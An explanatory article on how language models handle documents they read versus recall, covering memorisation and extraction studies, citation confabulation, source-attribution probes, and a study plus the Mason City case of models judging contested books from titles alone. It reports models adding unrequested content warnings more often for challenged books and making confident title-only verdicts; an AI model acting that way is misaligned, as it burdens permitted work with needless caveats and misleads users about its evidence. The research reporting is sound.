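# How AI models judge documents they have read and documents they only remember

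## How does reading a document differ from recalling it?

People use large language models to summarise novels, check contracts, grade research papers and decide whether a book deserves its reputation. The model can read the document if the user pastes it in or a search tool fetches it. Otherwise, it relies on whatever it retained from training. It can reach different verdicts on the same document in these two cases, and the user usually can't tell which source it used.

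### Tokens, weights and the context window

Engineers call the small pieces tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. For Anthropic's Claude models, one token comes to about 3.5 characters of English, according to the company's *Glossary*.

Developers train a model on an enormous collection of text. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's weights to make that token slightly more likely next time. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. The finished model doesn't contain the texts themselves, but its weights carry traces of them in a form that nobody can simply look up. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, defines parametric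 knowledge as the knowledge that a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights, or parameters. Parametric memory is everything a model retains in this way, true or false.

The context is the text the model has in front of it as it answers: the question, the conversation so far, any attached document or search result, and instructions the application adds without showing the user. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory. Its maximum size, the context window, is a million tokens for Anthropic's current models, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) measured 150 public-domain novels, which averaged 147,173 tokens and ranged from 9,780 to 488,101, so the window would hold even the longest of them twice. However, Anthropic warns that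 accuracy and recall fall as the window fills.

A model can use all the preceding tokens in its context to generate each new token of an answer. It also needs its weights to read a document, since without them it could not process English. Reading and recalling therefore use the same network, and they differ in whether the document's text is in the input.

### One question by two routes

Philip K. Dick's 1962 novel *The Man in the High Castle* is set in a United States that Germany and Japan have divided between them after winning the Second World War. Several characters read *The Grasshopper Lies Heavy*, a novel in which the Allies won. In 2015 Amazon launched a television series with the same title as Dick's book, and in the series the *Grasshopper* is a forbidden film. Suppose a user asks a model what *The Grasshopper Lies Heavy* is in Dick's novel.

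If the user attaches nothing, the model answers closed-book. The context holds a few dozen tokens, none of them from the novel, and the weights alone determine how likely each continuation is. After the words "it is a", both "novel" and "film" have some support, because the training text probably included articles on the book alongside many recaps of the series. Augenstein calls this intra-memory conflict, in which the training data contradict each other on a point, and it can make a model's answers uncertain and unstable. The phrase "in Dick's novel" makes the correct answer more likely, and a strong model of 2026 would very probably give it, but it would have no page to cite as support.

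If the user attaches the full text, the model can consult it while answering. It can draw directly on the scenes in which characters pass the book around and argue about it. The user can also ask for the relevant passage and check it.

Much everyday use falls between reading and recalling. A model with a search tool may look for more material before it answers, and Anthropic says Claude makes this choice afresh on every turn. If the search returns the novel, the answer is open-book, but if it returns a plot summary, what the model tells the user about the novel is still second-hand. The novel can also drop out of the context partway through a conversation. When the window is nearly full, some applications have the model summarise everything so far and replace the original with the summary. If the user later asks about chapter three, the context contains only what the summary kept of it.

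A model can still draw on its memory of a text when it is given the text to read. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), researchers gave a model a version of *Harry Potter* in which many characters, including Voldemort, had new names. The model's summary still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort".

### What a recalled answer draws on

A closed-book answer can contain passages of the document that the model retained from training. How much it retains varies widely between books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports near-verbatim recovery of up to 97.5% of *The Great Gatsby* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 0.1% of *Catch-22*.

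Perhaps more often, the material is secondary description, meaning any text about the document, such as a review, plot summary, abstract, news report or catalogue note. A model's training data may include hundreds of accounts of a famous book but not the book itself. Secondary descriptions can be accurate, but they also leave things out, repeat one another's mistakes and sometimes describe a book's screen version instead of the book.

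When both of these provide little information, a model can still guess. The title, author and genre narrow the range of plausible plots, and training rewards plausible continuations.

In *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for detailed plot summaries of fifty well-known books, without giving them the text or internet access. He told them to summarise the original books, not film or television adaptations. The same models then scored every summary from 1 to 10 against a human-written one. Scores for Dick's *The Man in the High Castle* averaged 5.9 with a standard deviation of 2.7, and the summaries ranged from almost perfect to almost worthless. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 1 for a story about "Franklod Farnsworth", an amateur scientist who invents a time machine.

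Coronado-Blázquez concludes that the model was clearly working from the Amazon series. That would explain the multiple realities in the ending. But Farnsworth and his machine appear in neither the series nor the book, and they look more like stock science fiction. So even when a summary is this bad and the true plot is known, it is hard to tell whether the model remembered the wrong work or guessed from the genre.

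The model that awarded the score, Llama 3.1-8b, also made a smaller error when it wrote that the summary had left out "the film" *The Grasshopper Lies Heavy*. Its context contained a human-written summary of the novel and an instruction to ignore outside knowledge, so the film presumably came from its parametric memory of the series. The example shows how such errors arise, but these were small models from early 2025, and it isn't evidence of how common the errors are in the models of late 2026.

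### Why fluent prose does not reveal the route

Farnsworth was easy to spot because he was absurd, but a recalled summary with the right characters in roughly the right order contains no such clue. A model produces text by the same next-token process whether or not it has the book in front of it, so its sentences can be smooth either way. Hicke and colleagues asked nine models to summarise each of their 150 novels, sometimes with the full text in the prompt and sometimes with only the title and author. They collected 5,400 summaries, covering every combination.

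Reading and recall are hardest to tell apart when the answer is correct. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, point out that if the supplied text and the model's memory agree, both can produce the same words, so the words alone cannot show which source the model used. They therefore ran nine models with and without a given Wikipedia passage and compared the internal states, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to its output. A classifier used the differences to separate passages old enough to be in the training data from later ones, scoring between 0.71 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Measures of how predictable the passage was to the model scored 0.55 to 0.60. The classifier detects likely exposure in training, which makes recall possible, but Yu and colleagues say explicitly that it cannot establish which source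 a particular answer used. The signal also collapsed on another benchmark, so it is unclear how widely the method works.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, examined more directly whether a model was reading or recalling, by building prompts that left only one source available. They first tested which names a model could produce from memory. If it could produce a name, they deleted that name from the passage so that the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it. A small classifier working on the model's internal states then identified the source with an F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of up to 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the wording of the passages reached about 0.65 to 0.67. The internal states therefore contain information about the source, but ordinary chatbot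 users cannot examine them. Error rates rose by as much as 70% when a model drew on the wrong source, though drawing on the right one did not guarantee a correct answer.

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can report where their answers came from, using single-sentence documents and simple facts. Four models answered "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. They attributed the answer to the document if it had stated the fact, and to their own knowledge if it was about something else. The researchers then altered the models' working state between the answer and the follow-up question. Swapping the document for another never changed the attribution. Replacing the internal record of the question and answer with one from a different run changed it every time, even though the words stayed the same. The reports evidently depend on an internal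 record made when the model answers. The experiments do not show whether this record reflects use of the document or only the presence of a relevant one, and the researchers do not claim that such reports are accurate in general. The results also may not extend to longer documents, such as novels.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested methods that try to trace a model's answer to particular parts of its context. When the model also remembered what the text said, every method was close to chance at telling whether the answer came from the text or memory.

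### Three kinds of question

Whether a model has read a document or only remembers it matters more for some questions than for others. A user may ask what the document says, whether it is right or good, or what other people say about it, and each question requires different evidence.

The text of Dick's novel is the authority on what the novel says about the *Grasshopper*. If a thousand web pages called the *Grasshopper* a film, they would be either describing the series or wrong about the novel.

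Judging whether a document is right or good requires its text, but the text alone is not enough. Reading a research paper that reports a cure establishes only that the cure was reported. Whether the drug works depends on the paper's data and on what other trials found. Similarly, judging Dick's ending requires both the ending itself and some view of what endings ought to do.

Reputation is the proper source only for questions about what others say about a document. Dick's book won a Hugo, one of the leading prizes for science fiction, the year after it came out, and Ursula K. Le Guin thought it might be the genre's first big lasting contribution to American literature. Neither fact could be learned from the first edition. A model may answer such questions quite well by recalling what others have written about the book.

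A model asked whether a novel is good may cite its Hugo Award, presenting the book's reputation as an assessment of its quality. Agreement among many competent readers is some evidence of quality, and may be enough for choosing a holiday book, but the answer should credit those readers with the judgment. When readers disagree about a book, the model may simply be repeating whichever side wrote more.

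### The same novel in formal terms

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) defines terms that make these distinctions exact. "Hallucination" usually means fluent output that is false or unsupported, but researchers have used the word inconsistently. In the paper's opening example, a model is given a sentence saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would mark this as an error because it contradicts the source, while a researcher in general question answering would accept it as true.

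To decide such cases, Liu and colleagues require three choices. The reference world model, W, is whatever counts as the truth for the task: a document, a database, the state of a web page. The view function, V, picks out the part of W that the model can see for a given input x. The conflict policy, P, determines which source prevails when sources disagree. With these fixed, a truth function T assigns every claim c in the answer one of three values:

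T(x, c) ∈ {true, false, unknown}

An answer counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is labeled false. A claim that the reference doesn't cover, such as one about what Juliana Frink does after the last page of Dick's novel, is labeled unknown and does not count as a hallucination.

| Request | Reference | What the model can see of it | Which source prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the novel, full text attached | The novel | All of it | The novel, over memory |
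| Summarise the novel, title only | The novel | Nothing | The novel, over memory |
| Describe the novel's reception, full text attached | Reviews, prizes and similar records | Nothing | Those records, over memory |

Removing the novel from the prompt changes the model's view of the book but not which book the prompt refers to. "The *Grasshopper* is a film" is just as false of Dick's book when the model has only the title. Coronado-Blázquez's instruction to summarise the book and no adaptation made the reference clear, but it did not give the model the text. The view also depends on the question. If a user attaches the whole novel and asks about its reception, the text contains none of the relevant evidence.

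"Is it a good novel?" is harder to fit into this scheme because no reference exists that everyone would accept. Liu and colleagues concede that open-ended questions lack a complete reference and that the choice of policy can be subjective when sources disagree. They ask only that evaluators state their choices. In their definition, the truth function checks claims against the reference regardless of where the claims came from. If a model guesses a summary from the title and the guesses happen to be right, the summary passes just as a summary of the attached text would.

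## What does a model remember of a document it was trained on?

A model retains nearly the whole text of a handful of famous novels from its training. It retains far less of most books, and from a research paper it may retain only a title and a surname or two, or nothing.

Researchers usually investigate what a model remembers of a document by getting it to reproduce the text and comparing the result with the original. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the model's weights hold the text in some form, from extraction, where the model actually writes the text out. Extraction requires memorisation, but a model may have memorised text that nobody manages to extract. Any fluent writer of English might produce "two cups on the table" by chance, so researchers generally want a match of at least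 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they treat it as evidence of memorisation.

### Whole books

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang measured extraction from four commercial models of 2025. Their score, near-verbatim recall, divides the number of matched words, m, by the number of words in the book, |B|:

nv-recall = m / |B|

To find m, a program looks for runs of identical words in the book and the model's output. It joins runs that only a few differing words separate, then discards any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. That threshold is well above the usual 37, so chance matches should almost never count. These are some of the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025:

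| Book | Words in the book | Words matched | Near-verbatim recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *1984* | 100,024 | 95,512 | 0.955 |
| *Frankenstein* | 69,704 | 65,714 | 0.943 |
| *The Hobbit* | 95,343 | 66,891 | 0.702 |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 73,566 | 7,396 | 0.101 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 292,416 | 16,501 | 0.056 |
| *Beloved* | 97,759 | 1,957 | 0.020 |
| *Catch-22* | 174,344 | 243 | 0.001 |

*1984* and *Beloved* are almost the same length, but the model reproduced nearly fifty times as much of *1984*. Fame alone would not have predicted this. Toni Morrison's *Beloved* is a fixture of university courses, and the title of Joseph Heller's *Catch-22* has become an ordinary English phrase. A user can't safely assume that a model has memorized a book just because the book is a classic.

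The sample is also biased towards high scores, because the researchers chose mainly books that a different model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised heavily in an earlier study. Even so, most of their experiments gave a recall of 10% or less. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended, and the attempt failed with every model, as expected.

A low score is much weaker evidence than a high one. If a model reproduces 95% of a novel, the text must be in its weights, but if it reproduces only 0.1%, the text may be absent or the attempt may have failed to extract it. Ahmed and colleagues usually made one run per book, and the output often followed the original for part of the first chapter before diverging. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of the first *Harry Potter* book, so its score of 4% partly reflects the refusal. A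 more thorough attempt with GPT-4.1 recovered more text. The scoring also misses passages that are reproduced out of order or in short fragments. The researchers therefore call their results a "loose lower bound" on what the models had memorised. Even 2% of *Beloved* is almost 2,000 words.

The unmatched output matters just as much to anyone who wants a model's judgment of a book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated about 100,000 words for *Beloved* that did not count as matches. Ahmed and colleagues inspected some of the unmatched output and found that, across all the books and models, it often kept the original's plot elements, themes and character names. In one GPT-4.1 passage, Ser Waymar faces the Others in the snow, as he does in the prologue to *A Game of Thrones*, but the sentences are not George R. R. Martin's. The researchers did not measure how accurate such material was, but a model can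 evidently retain some of a book's content with very little of its wording, and tests of near-verbatim recall do not measure how much content it retains this way.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a later paper by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), reports much higher figures, which are disputed. It found that modified versions of three models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books, counting any run of five consecutive words that also appears in the book. Cooper, who also co-wrote the extraction study above, argues that five words is far too short and that the prompts may have leaked some of the wording. The paper's controls put chance matches well below its results. But in the larger of its two main experiments, 77% of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words, which supports part of Cooper's criticism. Cooper accepts the longest matches, which run to hundreds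 of words, as genuine. GPT-4o still reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* when only runs of more than 50 words are counted. The evidence for heavy memorisation is therefore good for a few books like *Coraline* but much weaker for the average book in the study.

### How excerpts and descriptions feed memory

A model can remember passages from a book without having been trained on the whole book, because people quote books online. Chang, Cramer and colleagues devised an early test for such memory, called name cloze, in *Speak, Memory* (2023). They took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained exactly one name, blanked out the name and had a model fill it in. In one passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody "feeling really anxious, was determined to go to her". The missing name is Elizabeth, but nothing in the passage reveals it, and human accuracy on the task was 0%.

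GPT-4 filled in 6.8% of the names on average, and scored close to zero on most books. *Remember to Forget* (Zhang, Seminck and Amsili, 2024) gives its results by type of book. GPT-4 filled in 24.4% of the names in classics from before 1923 and 23.5% in science fiction and fantasy, but only 2.6% in novels nominated for the Pulitzer Prize and 1.1% in books from the Black Caucus of the American Library Association. It also tended to be more accurate on books with more Google hits, with a correlation of about 0.54. The models are now several generations old, but these results were early evidence that models remember some kinds of literature far better than others.

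Zhang and colleagues then used an open model, OLMo, to study how memory forms during training. OLMo's developers had published its training collection, Dolma, and hundreds of snapshots of the model. The researchers tested fourteen snapshots on four novels. Accuracy jumped towards the end of training for the two in the public domain, *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Mysteries of Udolpho*, but not for the two under copyright, *The Chosen* and *The Silmarillion*. The model probably reached the full texts of the public-domain novels at the time of the jump. OLMo could already fill in a name from *The Silmarillion* at an early snapshot, and its accuracy changed fairly little after that.

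The researchers concluded that excerpts scattered across the web can leave a model with some memory of a book even if its training collection lacks the full text. This inference is plausible, but it is based on only four books and very low scores. They also could not establish which part of Dolma the model had seen by each snapshot.

Another weakness of name cloze is that a model can guess the right name without remembering the passage. Zhang and colleagues found that the main character was the right answer for 29% of the English passages. A model that recognised the book and always named its main character would therefore have beaten the average score of every model in the comparison. On the *Silmarillion* passages, ChatGPT never answered "Melkor", which was correct eight times, and wrongly answered "Aragorn" four times. Aragorn is a hero of Tolkien's much more widely discussed *The Lord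 of the Rings*, so ChatGPT had apparently recognised Tolkien's world without remembering the passages.

*Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the test to scientific preprints and found that newer models were up to about 10% more accurate on passages from the training data than on other passages.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* provides more recent evidence on whether excerpts could account for what models remember. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues searched for the longest passages their models had reproduced in two collections of web text totaling more than 8 trillion tokens. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had trained on complete books, and 80 of their 81 test books appear in well-known pirated collections. But when the search ignored differences in case and punctuation, only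 about 13% of those long passages had no match, so a model could have learned most of them from the open web. Books with more ratings on Goodreads also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.70, but that figure is based on the disputed five-word measure.

### What models remember of research papers

People rarely quote a research paper at length, but other papers cite it, and each citation repeats its authors, title and year. A model can learn these details without being trained on the paper itself.

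Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, had 38 models list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked the 8,913 references that came back. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. A reference that was real, accurate and on topic scored 1, an invented one scored 0, and partly correct ones fell in between. For 16 models of known size, the scores followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near 0, climbs, and levels off near 1:

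quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

P is the model's size in billions of weights, and S is the number of catalogued works on the topic. According to this formula, a model with 405 billion weights should score about 0.81 on climate change and 0.35 on rural dropout prevention. A model with 8 billion weights should score about 0.26 and 0.04 on the same two topics.

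Larger models remember more, but even they remember some topics much better than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study at 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that closing this gap through size alone would take a model with tens of trillions of weights.

The same pattern appears within topics. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for the 405B version. The smallest models sometimes repeated themselves. Llama 3.2 1B produced nine references on political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years. Mid-sized models often named a real paper but got its journal, year or authors wrong, which a user may find harder to notice than an invented paper.

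Size explains about 42% of the variation and topic about 18%. Training also matters, since models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23. The number of catalogued works is only a rough stand-in for what the models saw in training. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, which is a conflict of interest, but the other authors ran the comparison with human reviewers. In that comparison, the service failed to recognize some real papers but never passed a fake one.

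The scores may still overstate how well a model remembers any particular paper. The models chose which references to list, probably the ones they remembered best, but they can't choose which paper a user asks about. A model can also cite a paper perfectly yet be unable to state its findings or report that the journal later retracted it.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *EconCausal*, tested recall in the opposite direction, from a study's content to its title. They took 68 studies from leading economics and finance journals and gave 19 models the setting, the treatment and the outcome measured in each, but not the result. Many economists would recognise one of the benchmark's examples, a minimum-wage rise from $4.25 to $5.05 during a regional recession, as David Card and Alan Krueger's study of New Jersey. The models had no search tools and had to give the right title, the right journal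 and at least one author.

Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, succeeded 22.7% of the time on average, and open models 0.6%. The closed average hides a very wide spread:

| Model | Studies correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4% |

The open models in the test had between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, so their poor results may reflect their size more than their openness. Models that could identify a study were not consistently better at predicting the direction of its result. But Lee and colleagues point out that a model that cannot name a study may still remember the result.

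### Stored facts that a model fails to retrieve

When a model gets a fact wrong, it may never have stored the fact in its weights, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it for that question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable answers to either task were right. To test whether the model could retrieve the fact, they removed the article and asked four ordinary questions, two in each direction. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse would ask which band played its first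 gig at the Boardwalk club. The model had to pass the same threshold on all four questions.

Leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to retrieve 26–34% when they answered immediately. When they could reason before answering, this fell to 11–12%.

Models had trouble with obscure facts mainly because they could not retrieve what they had stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It could immediately retrieve 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages, but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Models also struggled more with reverse questions, but this disadvantage disappeared when they only had to recognise the answer in a list.

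In models designed to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they had failed to retrieve directly, but at most about a fifth of the facts they had not stored. If a model misremembers an event in a novel, asking it to think again may therefore work, but mainly if it stored the event.

These percentages would probably be lower for most books and papers. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because developers are likely to prioritize it in training, and they tested only short, single facts. A minor scene in an obscure novel is much more likely to be missing from the weights. If it is missing, further reasoning would mostly give the model better arguments for a guess.

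## How do models judge contested books from the title alone?

Disputes over school library books are often about one scene in a long novel. A model may never have stored that scene, but it has probably stored the dispute, because news reports, press releases and campaign websites repeatedly name the same books and people's objections to them. When asked about such a book by title, the model can therefore give a confident verdict based more on the dispute than on the book's text.

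### Four hundred books, no text

Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, tested how models judge books from the title alone. They took 200 titles, including *Gender Queer* and *Beloved*, from the American Library Association (ALA) records of challenges, which are formal requests to remove a book from a school or library or restrict access to it. Many challenges fail, so a challenged book may still be on the shelves almost everywhere. They took another 200 books, including *Jane Eyre* and *Life of Pi*, from the literary canon and bestseller lists, roughly matching them to the first group by period and genre.

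The researchers wrote 17 prompts with blanks for the title and author. Some were plain requests for a plot summary or the main themes. In others the user was a 13-year-old reader, a parent, a teacher planning a lesson or a librarian writing a catalogue note. In February 2026, six models answered every prompt about each of the 400 books, which produced 40,800 answers. The prompts contained none of the books' text.

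A program then searched the answers for keywords. It counted phrases such as "mature content" as warnings, phrases such as "depends on" as hesitation, and other terms as mentions of topics such as sex, violence and race. People checked a tenth of the answers and agreed with the program 94% of the time.

The models refused to discuss a book in only 30 answers (0.07%). Of these, 27 were about challenged books, for which the refusal rate was 0.13%. Yu and colleagues conclude that researchers who study ways around refusals have nothing to get around here. The low rate also means that the models almost never declined a question because they didn't have the book, although an answer with a caveat about hazy memory would not have counted as a refusal.

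Instead of refusing, the models added warnings, and they did so more often for challenged books:

| Model | Warnings, challenged books | Warnings, other books | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.9% | 32.6% | 15.3 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 51.9% | 39.1% | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 30.1% | 11.4 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 36.3% | 10.0 |
| Qwen-Plus | 42.0% | 32.6% | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.7% | 29.3% | 8.4 |

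Hesitation was also 2 to 5 points more common for challenged books, with the widest gap in GPT-4o. All six models are now at least a generation old.

The wording of the prompt affected the gap in warnings more than the choice of model did. The gap was 13.5 points when a parent asked whether to let a 14-year-old read the book, and 2.7 points when the user asked for a plot summary. When the user asked for the most controversial or explicit scenes, the models warned about nearly everything, and the gap reversed to −1.5 points.

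The widest gap, 19 points, came from the prompt for a catalogue note on why the book "has been challenged or restricted in some places". That wording presupposes a challenge, but the researchers had found none on record for half the books. A well-informed model would list the objections to *Gender Queer* and report no known objections to *Jane Eyre*. The keyword program would record a difference in warnings, even though the model had only reported each book's reputation and judged neither book.

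The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. The gaps average 9.1 points across the 17 prompts but 11.2 across the six models, even though both sets describe the same answers and every prompt was used equally often. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though its direction is clear enough.

### Do the models exaggerate?

The models mentioned sexual content in 87.5% of answers about challenged books and 44.5% of answers about the others, the largest difference of any topic. They mentioned violence less often for challenged books (76%) than for the others (86%), which Yu and colleagues attribute to the wars and revolutions in classics such as *Les Misérables*.

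To find out whether the models were exaggerating, the researchers needed to know how many of the books really contain sexual content. They estimated 65% of the challenged books and 5% of the others, and then applied a formula from an economic theory of stereotypes. According to the theory, people overrate whatever sets a group apart from a comparison group. If p₁ is the true share of challenged books with sexual content and p₀ the true share of the others, the expected rate of mentions for challenged books is

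(1 + γ)p₁ − γp₀

The parameter γ measures exaggeration. At γ = 0 the models reproduce the true rate, and as γ rises they push the challenged books further away from the comparison group. With the two estimates filled in, the formula becomes

0.65(1 + γ) − 0.05γ = 0.65 + 0.60γ

Yu and colleagues give γ as about 0.22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.53 for GPT-4o. The formula then predicts rates of 0.65 + 0.13 = 0.78 for Claude and 0.65 + 0.32 = 0.97 for GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues note that both predictions are close to the observed rates and conclude that the models over-apply the rule that restricted books contain sexual content.

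However, the agreement is not evidence for the rule. Once the two true shares are fixed, γ is the only unknown, and solving for it with Claude's observed rate of 78% gives (0.78 − 0.65) / 0.60 = 0.22. Putting 0.22 back into the formula therefore has to return 78%. Any other rate of mentions would have fitted just as well, with a different γ.

The comparison books can test the theory because γ was not fitted to them. If models exaggerate the contrast between the groups, they should mention sexual content too rarely for these ordinary books. Swapping the groups in the formula gives 0.05 − 0.60γ, which is −0.08 for Claude and −0.27 for GPT-4o. A rate can't be negative, so the theory predicts practically no mentions. The six models' actual rates averaged 44.5%, and none was below 38%.

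The models also understate the gap between challenged books and the others. The researchers estimate that the share of books with sexual content differs by 60 points between the two groups, but the share for which models mention it differs by only 43 points on average and 52 in the most extreme model. Mentions exceeded the estimated share by 22.5 points for challenged books and by 39.5 for the others. This looks more like a habit of bringing up sexual content whatever the book than a stereotype about challenged books.

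The answers could still reflect some stereotyping. If every answer about a book with sexual content mentions it, then to reach the observed totals, the models must also mention it in about 64% of answers on challenged books without such content, compared with 42% for other books without it. A book's reputation might explain that difference, but so might errors in the estimates of how many books have sexual content. Those estimates rest on the ALA's records, which list what complainants objected to, and on a manual check of 40 books from each group, a fifth of the total. The difference would disappear if the true share of challenged books with sexual content were 79% instead of 65%, and a sample of 40 could easily be wrong by that much.

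A mention may also be a reassurance that a topic is absent, because Yu and colleagues counted answers that named or discussed a topic whether or not the book contained it. For example, telling a worried parent that there is no sexual content in *Pride and Prejudice* counts as mentioning sexual content. Several of the prompts practically invite such reassurance, which would help explain the high rate for ordinary books.

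Yu and colleagues suggest that models learn from news and press releases to associate certain titles with certain content. This is plausible, but they describe their analysis as correlational. The study also didn't repeat the questions with the books attached, which would be necessary to tell how many of the warnings came from a book's reputation and how many a reader of the book would also have given.

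### Mason City, Iowa

In May 2023 Iowa's governor signed a law that bars school libraries from holding any book with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". Teachers and librarians could face discipline for breaking it, and the state gave districts no guidance on complying. In an essay for *The New York Times* that September, Bridgette Exman, an assistant superintendent in the Mason City school district, described what her staff did. They merged several lists of commonly challenged books, dropped those challenged for reasons other than sex, and kept only those the district's libraries owned. Pendharkar (2023), in *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban*, reports that this left about 50 titles.

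For each title, the staff asked ChatGPT whether the book contained a description of a sex act. ChatGPT answered yes for 19 books, and the district removed them. They included *Beloved*, *The Color Purple*, *The Handmaid's Tale* and *Friday Night Lights*, H. G. Bissinger's non-fiction account of a Texas high-school football team.

The published accounts describe people asking a model about a book by title, and none mentions anyone pasting in the text. In *An Iowa school district is using ChatGPT*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew which books the model had trained on, and that it could hardly give a useful answer about a text it hadn't been trained on. Even a later model reproduced very little of *Beloved* word for word, but a model may still have learned that a scene exists from reviews and complaints that describe it.

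The district judged three of the 19 answers wrong, and those books went back on the shelves. Two were novels, *The Absolutely True Diary of a Part-Time Indian*, by Sherman Alexie, and *Killing Mr. Griffin*, by Lois Duncan. The third was *Friday Night Lights*, which Exman put back after rereading it. Bissinger told Hlas (2023), in *"Friday Night Lights" no longer banned in Mason City schools*, that he had purposely kept sex out of the book. ChatGPT may have mixed it up with the television drama of the same name, but that is a guess.

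The other 16 stayed off the shelves, but this doesn't mean someone found the scene in each of them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iowa schools will reverse 'Friday Night Lights' ban after backlash* (2023), the staff verified 13 of the 19 through review sites such as BookLooks and Common Sense Media. For the other six, they read the whole book or used detailed summaries to find the relevant chapters. Review sites may quote the passages in question, so checking them had some value, but for most of the list the district was comparing one second-hand account with another.

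The Intercept argued that the choice of titles had shaped the outcome before ChatGPT was involved, because every title came from lists of books that campaigners already wanted removed. This also makes ChatGPT's accuracy hard to judge, since a program that always answered yes might have been right quite often on a list of only books with a sexual reputation. ChatGPT evidently did more than that, because it cleared over 30 of them. Exman knew some of the texts from her years as an English teacher, but she describes no systematic check of the ones ChatGPT cleared.

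Her defence rests mainly on those 30 titles. News outlets ran headlines saying the district had used AI to remove books, and she replied that it had used AI to keep them. She reports that administrators elsewhere in Iowa told teachers to remove any book they had not read or could not fully remember. A former student of hers, teaching in another district, was left with three of five bookshelves empty. Losing 16 books is minor by comparison. The defence is reasonable, but it depends on what Mason City would otherwise have done with the 50 titles, which nobody can know. It doesn't require ChatGPT to have been right, because if the model wrongly cleared a book, students could still read it. However, that mistake would have left teachers exposed to the penalties the district was trying to avoid.

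### Different questions, different verdicts

In Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023), a reporter reworded the question and asked ChatGPT whether any of the same 19 titles contained "explicit or sexual scenes". ChatGPT said that four did, that six more had "mature themes", and that the remaining nine had little or no explicit sexual content. It put Khaled Hosseini's *The Kite Runner* in this last group, but when asked separately, it confirmed that the novel describes a sexual assault.

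Part of this spread comes from how the questions were worded. A book can describe a sex act without being explicit, and Iowa's law covered any description. But wording alone can't easily explain the two replies about *The Kite Runner*. If the model had been working from the text, a user could have settled the matter by asking for the passage. Yu and colleagues placed *The Kite Runner* among their unchallenged books while acknowledging isolated challenges to it, so a model has good reason to mention sex for at least one book in that group.

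The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in August that Texas Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick wanted to lower the state ratings of schools that kept books he considers obscene. Patrick had adopted a list of 2,266 titles. *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections* (Stroshane, 2026) says that AI generated most of the list. Stroshane, who writes for the ALA's Office for Intellectual Freedom, asked ChatGPT to summarise the educational merits of each book on it. ChatGPT listed merits even for the books Patrick objected to most, including Ellen Hopkins's *Crank*, which Mason City had removed in 2023 based on the answer to a different question.

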